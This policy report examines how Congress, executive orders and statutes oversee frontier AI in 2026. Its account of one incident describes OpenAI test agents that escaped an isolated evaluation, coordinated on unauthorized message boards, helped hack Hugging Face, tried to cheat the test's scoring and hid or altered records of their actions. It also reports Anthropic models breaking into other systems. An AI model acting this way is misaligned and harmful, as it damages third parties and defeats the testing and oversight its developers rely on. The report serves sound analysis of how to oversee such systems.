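# Designing lasting institutions to oversee frontier AI: laws, expert bodies and public input

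## What oversight of frontier AI has to do, and what existed in December 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them and release new ones every few months. Overseeing frontier AI means finding out what these companies (called "frontier developers" in bills before Congress) are building, judging whether it could do severe harm, and making them change course if it could. In the United States, Congress and the White House have relied on committee hearings, presidential orders and voluntary agreements with companies. As of early December 2026, there was no federal statute on frontier models, but three states had passed their own and several bills were pending in Congress.

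The events of 2026 give an idea of what oversight has to do. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of skill at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials changed their tone and conduct after months of dismissing national security worries about AI. In June the government used export controls against two Anthropic models. Access stopped on June 12 and came back on July 1, by the company's account in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the break-in began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with an unreleased model. Oversight limited to products on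 sale would not have covered that model.

### Hearings, orders, statutes and rules

In June 2026 a House cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing to question witnesses from Google's threat intelligence group, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a civil liberties group) and the company Corridor Security. The month before, Anthropic had shown committee members a live demonstration of Mythos. By November, House Republicans had introduced four bills on AI cyberthreats, as ExecutiveGov reported in *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The hearing obliged no company to do anything, because a committee can gather facts and draw attention but cannot order a developer to change its conduct.

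An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and any later president can revoke it. The current example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

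Agencies are the executive branch departments and offices that carry out orders and laws. The Commerce Department is the agency closest to frontier AI because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. The Biden administration launched CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. A year later, Congress still had not formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Since Lutnick could rename CAISI, another secretary could presumably close it.

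A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It stays in force until the legislature repeals it, it expires or a court strikes it down. One example is California's SB 53. According to Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law*, the statute requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident (the law's term for the most serious mishaps) to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

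Legislators usually leave much of a law's technical detail to an agency, which fills it in through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, answers them and issues a final rule with the force of law. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Commerce Department official would use this process to settle, within 180 days, the minimum contents of a safety framework, among other things. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models.

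The same bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of fine-tuning as well as the first training run. In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one that was among the most capable when it appeared, as Mythos was. The bill's threshold stands in for capability, which is much harder to measure. Other bills use different thresholds, one of them 10^25 operations and another $100 million in computing costs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

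### Why a bill takes so long

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which goes to the committee in charge of its subject. The committee can hold hearings on the bill, then amend it and vote on it in a session called a markup, or it can take no action. If the committee approves the bill, the chamber's leaders decide whether and when it "reaches the floor", meaning that all the members vote on it. The other chamber has its own committees and floor votes, and both chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the president.

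A minority of senators can keep debate open indefinitely (the filibuster), so a contested bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. By mid-September none had reached the floor, and Obernolte was calling it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

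The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 and which went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce. Its timetable kept slipping. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a push for a September markup. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that by the end of November Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. When this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unfinished bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

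The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework. Even if the president had signed it on the day it was introduced, the first deadline would have fallen in late July 2027, several generations of models later.

Some of the delay is useful, because a bill rushed through in June would have kept the Great American AI Act's original preemption clause, which would displace state law with federal law. In July Bullock called the act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping. Trahan's November revision would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

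Congress can also act more quickly by attaching measures to bills it has to pass every year, such as the one that authorizes defence spending, which a president finds hard to veto. In November 2026 leaders of both parties in the House backed adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill. Wiblin suggests that funding for CAISI is a natural candidate for the same approach. The approach probably suits a budget line or a single power better than a whole regulatory scheme, which takes longer to draft than a year-end deal allows.

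### Six tests for any arrangement

A designer can put the same six questions to a hearing, an executive order, an agency or a private auditor:

- Information: can it see inside the companies?
- Expertise: does it understand what it sees?
- Authority: can it compel change?
- Speed: can it act in time?
- Durability: does it survive a new president, or fading attention?
- Public accountability: does it answer to the public?

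Information comes first because the companies hold nearly all of it. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the risks of AI, says Congress should make company staff testify under oath about which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. Officials may know some of this through voluntary access, but these are basic facts, and a bank examiner would not need a public hearing to get the equivalent. The law's wording also matters. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

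Overseers need expertise to make use of what they see, and this requirement may be getting harder to meet. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behaviour harder to explain. Purser's institute has a stake in the argument because it wants compulsory audits, but auditors would face this difficulty as much as anyone else. It isn't obvious where the experts would come from. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants compulsory government reviews, says outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, similarly concludes that the government has to do the checking at first, because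 a private market for it does not yet exist.

The voluntary arrangements fail the test of authority almost by definition, because a company that disliked the terms could leave. The government did stop two Anthropic models in June, using its powers over exports. That was the most forceful federal intervention of the year that is publicly known in any detail, and it took effect at once, but it does badly on other tests. ARI (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. A developer cannot comply with an unstated standard, and the public cannot tell whether officials are applying it to every company alike. The next administration might also interpret the export powers quite differently.

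How fast an overseer needs to act depends on how fast the thing it oversees changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules by saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Federal rules that take a year to write should be judged by the same standard. An overseer probably needs to act within hours or days in an emergency, but can take longer over ordinary rules, where taking comments and answering them is worth some delay.

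A new president can undo an executive order, but oversight can also weaken under the same president if political attention fades. Wiblin counts the Hugging Face break-in among the events that did most to build support in Congress for action, and expects a larger shift to take another shock at least as bad. If that is right, support will come in bursts, and whatever Congress sets up during one has to keep its staff, budget and access in the quiet years afterwards.

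The last test, accountability, is the easiest to confuse with popularity. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so a strict overseer might well be popular. But accountability requires published reasons, a chance for outsiders to object before a decision, and someone whom voters or their representatives can remove. It conflicts with speed, and with the secrecy that information about model security sometimes requires. No arrangement is likely to do well on all six tests, which is a reason to combine several.

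### The position in December 2026

Federal policy rests on the June executive order and on an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. Both are voluntary for the companies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws. In Congress, three texts set out most of the choices:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the Obernolte and Trahan bill of July 2026 on catastrophic risk from frontier models, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out clause by clause; Trahan outlined revisions on November 19 but had released no new bill text a week later.
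- The SAFE AI Act is so far an outline for a bipartisan bill of federal safety requirements that would leave states free to go further, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on October 16, is the company's own proposal for testing, outside evaluation and a narrow government power to block dangerous models, as CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

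Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a separate proposal also called the SAFE AI Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as a testing process under a federal standards institute.

Another proposal, Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, would require the National Security Agency to review models before release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further, pausing advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been drafting a bill on catastrophic risk with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

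The November 3 elections changed who will decide among these. From January 2027 Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, according to Lau and colleagues' December 1 count. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Even with every Democrat in favour, a bill needs four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and eleven, along with about 31 House Republicans, to override a veto. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, but that a veto-proof majority for strong rules is not, at today's level of concern. A federal statute in 2027 therefore depends on a bill that Trump will sign, a deal inside must-pass legislation, or a large Republican defection.

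Democrats have not settled on a bill either. On December 4, AP found no clear consensus about which core ideas would make it into final legislation, or about whether federal rules should displace state ones. There is also disagreement about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select committee, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has not said whether he supports a joint House-Senate committee.

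## When to use a congressional hearing, and what it cannot do

The Democrats who take over the committees in January 2027 can start hearings at once, long before they can pass a law. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joking on election night that printing all the subpoenas would take new forests. How much the hearings add to the oversight of frontier AI will depend on whether the committees can get facts that the companies would rather keep private, and on whether anyone acts on those facts.

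### How a hearing works

The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and picks most of the witnesses. The minority normally chooses one or two. Minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). So in August 2026, House Democrats who wanted to hear the heads of the AI companies under oath had to write to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

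Most witnesses come by invitation, which they can decline. A committee can compel them with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. In the House, most committee chairs can issue one alone, while Senate committees usually need a vote or the consent of the senior minority member. Someone who defies a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt of Congress, but only if the whole chamber votes to refer the case and the Justice Department agrees to bring it. That department answers to the president, so a subpoena to a company the president favours may be hard to enforce. Congress can also file a civil lawsuit to enforce a subpoena, but the case can outlast the Congress that filed it.

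Putting a witness under oath probably matters less than people tend to think. Lying under oath is perjury, but knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime even without an oath. Neither law requires a witness to give a clear answer.

The threat of a subpoena can persuade companies to testify when an invitation does not. On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but nobody from OpenAI was on the panel. The subcommittee's chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days after the hearing, an OpenAI executive testified under oath to the New York City Council. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI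 and Google had agreed to come after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Menin asked the four companies that came, including Meta, to quantify the risk of something cataclysmic, and concluded that none of them could.

After a hearing, members usually send witnesses further written questions, and the committee publishes the testimony. The chair may then draft a bill, start an investigation or do nothing.

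Members of Congress can also ask questions outside hearings, in ways that news reports often confuse. Any member can write to a company, but the company doesn't have to reply. A briefing is a private meeting, normally without an oath or a public transcript. In an investigation, committee staff collect documents and interview people over weeks or months, and the chair can issue subpoenas if needed. An investigation may end with a hearing. Investigations are slower, but they suit frontier AI better when the facts are in logs and internal messages, because staff have to read these before anyone can ask good questions about them.

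### Fire alarms and police patrols

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that committees seldom inspected agencies' work because legislators had chosen a form of oversight that took less effort. Other political scientists had seen the lack of inspections as neglect. In police-patrol oversight, a committee examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, which legislators preferred, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Legislators step in when someone complains.

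The argument assumes that legislators want credit from potential supporters. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time reviewing decisions that have hurt no one, which earns them no credit. They also review only a sample, so they miss some decisions that did hurt supporters. With a fire alarm, people bring those cases to legislators as complaints and do most of the work of finding them. McCubbins and Schwartz thought this could also serve the public well, because complaints about particular cases help settle what a vague statute requires.

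Federal agencies depend on Congress for their powers and money, so a committee that learns of a problem at an agency can rewrite its statute or cut its budget. It has no such power over a private company, and without a federal frontier AI law, there is often no rule the company could have broken.

Another difficulty is that someone outside has to notice the problem. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how hard that can be. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a setting it meant to keep isolated. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The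 agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat, and they looked for ways to hide or alter records of what they had done.

Hugging Face was a victim that could complain. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR noted agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and no outsider is known to have raised the alarm before July. The House cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing in June, during this period, and the notice in House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) lists its subject as frontier models and agents. The members had chosen the right topic but had no obvious way to learn what was happening inside OpenAI.

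That leaves few people who could raise an alarm. The company can, as OpenAI did on July 21, but it decides when and how much to tell. Employees can too. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which drew more attention in Congress than most testimony does. But an alarm from one person is easy to attack. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes how Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with advocacy groups, which Coxon denied.

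Outside evaluators can raise one too if the company lets them in. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI, accepted no payment, and published their assessment on August 26. It is the best public account of the incident, but it mostly covered one week in July and did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Hawley complained that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity.

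A more serious problem is that fire-alarm oversight responds only after harm has occurred. That is tolerable when an agency wrongly denies someone a permit, because Congress or a court can correct the mistake, but it is a poor way to oversee a model that could help cause a catastrophe. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, called the 2026 incidents "warning shots" and said that next time "we may not be so lucky".

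This is consistent with McCubbins and Schwartz's account, in which Congress has to create "fire alarms" by giving outsiders rights to information and somewhere to take complaints. Congress has created very few for frontier AI. A legal duty to report incidents would be one. Some routine monitoring, which they call "police patrols", also looks necessary, but their reasoning about incentives suggests that legislators won't keep it up, so a regulator or an auditor with regular access would have to do it.

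### How Congress responded to the break-in

Members of Congress reacted within days, but mostly by asking OpenAI for things:

- **Late July.** Altman was due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. On July 31 dozens of public interest groups and academics called for a congressional investigation, a request that FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* thought Republicans might not be inclined to grant.
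- **August 3.** The House cybersecurity panel asked Altman for a briefing, as reported in Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026).
- **August 10.** House Democrats sent Johnson their request for hearings, and sent the companies 23 numbered questions with a deadline of August 24. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Anthropic got a letter because it had disclosed on July 30 that its own models had broken into three organizations' systems.
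- **August 31.** A week after the deadline, OpenAI handed over some of the logs that House members had requested, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).
- **September 9.** Hawley opened an investigation with 16 questions and a deadline of October 1. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote separately, as Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports. The next day Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about OpenAI's models, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).
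- **September 30.** Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.
- **October.** Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Warner and two other Democrats introduced a bill on AI risk management, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes as part of a wider push before the elections.

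Other members had already proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July. In early September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

Congress discovered little of what the public knows about the incident. The main facts came from OpenAI's disclosure and METR's assessment, and Reuters reported that the agents had also communicated through a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites. Most of the figures Painter gave the senators had been public for five weeks. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists witnesses from METR, Apollo Research, Georgetown's law school and the security firm Dragos. These witnesses could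 explain the problem well, but only OpenAI could have said who knew about the agents' behaviour and when.

The hearing still produced useful testimony from Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor. He explained that hacking laws generally require proof of intent, a standard written for human beings, and urged strict liability (responsibility for damage without proof of fault) for the worst harms. The Hawley and Murphy bill addresses part of that problem. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator who knowingly runs an agent would be liable for hacking damage that the agent recklessly causes, and a developer would be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Hawley had announced his plans for a bill the day before the hearing, so the hearing probably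 did more to publicize the idea than to shape it.

The Senate investigation was led by a Republican chair and put more pressure on OpenAI than a letter from the minority could, so Mother Jones seems a little harsh in dismissing it as a mild concession to growing opposition to the industry. But OpenAI had given House members only part of what they asked for, and had done so late, without any visible penalty.

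### The record since 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley and proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models. The two senators published a similar framework that September, but Congress did not enact it.

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues tried a different format. They held nine private AI Insight Forums, where company heads, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates talked to senators. Participants may have been more candid in private, but nobody testified under oath and the public could not watch. In 2024 the group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to AP. In November 2026 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado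 Democrat, was still complaining of "a perception that we haven't done anything", WFTV reported.

No federal law on frontier models followed from the hearings or the forums in three and a half years, though Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* compares AI with data privacy, on which Congress has been trying to pass a law since the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal. Blaming the hearings would be unfair, since a bill can fail at many other stages. But a designer shouldn't count on a hearing to lead to a statute, even when the witnesses ask for regulation.

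### What research says about hearings

A common complaint is that members use hearings to perform. For *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park collected transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016, had people rate a sample of members' statements on how much they sent a political message rather than sought information, and trained a model to score the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had little power over legislation, as minority members do when one party holds both Congress and the White House. If that pattern holds, Democrats should have less reason to grandstand in 2027, although the prospect of a veto may make some of them feel just as powerless.

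The choice of witnesses affects how much a committee learns. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023). They found that some kinds of witness supply more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and which ones they invite. So a chair who wants to learn something can make a hearing much more useful by choosing witnesses well. But good witnesses cannot make up for members who don't follow the answers. Axios reported that the chair of one House oversight subcommittee admitted at a hearing that many members "are not experts".

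Oversight that lasts for months does seem to have effects. In *Investigating the President* (2014), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings between 1953 and 2006 with polls of presidential approval. Twenty more days of hearings in a month was associated with a drop of roughly 2.5 points in the president's approval rating, and a survey experiment also found that investigations lowered approval. In a 2016 book, they argue that the political damage leads presidents to change course, sometimes before Congress passes anything. In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight* (2016), Jason MacDonald and Robert McGrath argue that committees also use oversight to make agencies revisit decisions made under an earlier president. Their evidence is more about when committees hold hearings than about what agencies do afterwards, so it is weaker support for the view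 that oversight works.

All of this research concerns presidents and agencies. A company depends on customers and investors rather than voters, so it may respond quite differently. The results also come from sustained campaigns, which involve much more than a single afternoon hearing with five witnesses.

### When a hearing is the right tool

The research best supports hearings about the government's own conduct. In late 2026, for example, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, Congress began asking how the Commerce Department had policed chip sales to China. On November 19 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and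 colleagues. Huang then appeared at two hearings in early December, one private and one public, and did little to ease lawmakers' concerns, AP reported. Congress probably learned more from the records than from his testimony.

With companies, a hearing works best on a factual question that a particular person can answer but would prefer not to. A good example is when OpenAI first knew that its agents were using unauthorized message boards, since METR's assessment left this open and Hawley's accusation of recklessness depends on it. A chair should get the documents first, have staff interview the people involved, and be ready to issue a subpoena. Asking executives for the probability of catastrophe, as Menin did, has some value because it puts their uncertainty on the public record, but it gives legislators little they can act on.

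Hearings are also a quick way to challenge an official claim in public. When the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI executives on September 29, President Trump called it "morally binding". At a hearing the next day, Blumenthal objected that the companies could stop being morally bound. No agency could have published a careful response that quickly, and few would have wanted to contradict the president.

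A committee cannot stop a dangerous model or watch companies week by week. Details of how agents escaped a test may be too sensitive for an open session, in which case a closed one is better. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to assess incidents quickly and inform Congress's response, but as a voluntary group of members, it has no subpoena power. Congress could grant that power to a select or joint committee.

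Even a well-run investigation depends on who chairs it. At the June hearing, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for lasting attention to frontier AI, "even as the headlines fade". Hawley will lose the subcommittee chair in January, and the next chair can pursue the questions to OpenAI or drop them.

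## When to use an executive order, and how long it lasts

A president can act on frontier AI within days of an incident, without a committee chair's consent or a majority in either chamber of Congress. An executive order can direct federal staff to start work immediately, which a hearing cannot do. But it can impose requirements on companies only under powers that Congress or the Constitution has already granted, and a later president can revoke it. President Trump revoked the first major order on frontier AI on the day he took office in January 2025.

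### What an order can and cannot do

An executive order consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies about how to use their time and existing powers. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which models are skilled enough at hacking to warrant early government testing. It also tells the government's personnel office to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, and neither instruction needed a new law.

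A president can also set terms for what the government buys. Three days after that order, Trump issued a memorandum telling agency heads to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's policies, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings. The memorandum also says no vendor should be able to disable or substantially alter an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's prior approval. Another president could use contract terms to require every AI supplier to undergo outside audits. But these terms affect only companies that want the contracts, and courts expect the terms to relate to purchasing. Courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors in much of the country.

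An order has most force over a company when it directs an agency to use a power granted by statute, such as the export controls that stopped two Anthropic models in June. Without that backing, it cannot create a duty for a private business. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills that Congress had given him no authority to take. Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 is more modest and tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and contains no penalty.

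An executive order also cannot appropriate money. Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws, but the order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so it was unclear who would pay.

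### The 2023 order and what outlived it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave agencies dozens of instructions but placed only one real duty on companies, which was to report to the government. That duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's results in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Critics argued that the reporting duty stretched a law meant for defence supplies.

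The duty took effect in early 2024. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not issued a final version when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, almost 15 months after Biden signed the order. Trump revoked the order that day, along with nearly 80 other Biden orders and memoranda. Three days later he told agencies to identify any actions they had taken under it that conflicted with his own policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal one.

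The compulsory part of the order disappeared, but several other parts lasted. The threshold of 10^26 operations reappeared in California's SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act. A pilot scheme giving academic researchers access to computing power kept running. The AI Safety Institute also survived, probably because the order had not created it by name. The Commerce Department had set it up inside its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so revoking the order did not abolish it. By contrast, in the week it revoked the order, the administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which also originated in an executive order.

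The institute also had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the test results. But they continued after the institute became CAISI in June 2025. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI also accepted testing in May 2026, and that CAISI said it had done about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. So testing covered more companies under the second Trump administration than under Biden, though the government had lost its power to require reports.

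### From the December 2025 order to the September 2026 accord

Trump's order of December 11, 2025 was aimed at state governments. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would displace state rules, because an order cannot repeal a state law. The threat of lawsuits evidently did not stop New York, whose governor signed a frontier safety law later that month, or Illinois, which passed one in 2026.

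The next order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. Trump was expected to sign a draft on May 21 that would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models before their public release, but he postponed it, according to Mondaq. Industry figures and presidential advisers, including the investor David Sacks, lobbied against the draft. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

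Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may hand it over for testing before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer that takes part shows the government more than Biden's order required, since officials can test the model themselves instead of reading the company's account. But developers can refuse to take part, and the tests that decide which models are covered concern only hacking. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short to find the risks.

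The order does not mention CAISI, though it gives NIST a consulting role. It assigns most of the work to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the NSA's role but called the order a rehash of proposals from 2023 and from several bills. He also complained that the administration had dismantled much of what it was now rebuilding.

The September accord was a different kind of instrument. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. It says that frontier developers should have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

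- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several signers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators. Still, the accord changed the government's position, because administration officials had previously distrusted the groups best placed to do such reviews. According to the accord, it might make sense to put the recommendations into law later.

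The accord became somewhat more specific on December 3, when the companies met officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates at least let outsiders check whether a company has done what it promised. The accord could also have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter suggest that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That would matter in a negligence lawsuit, after someone had already been harmed.

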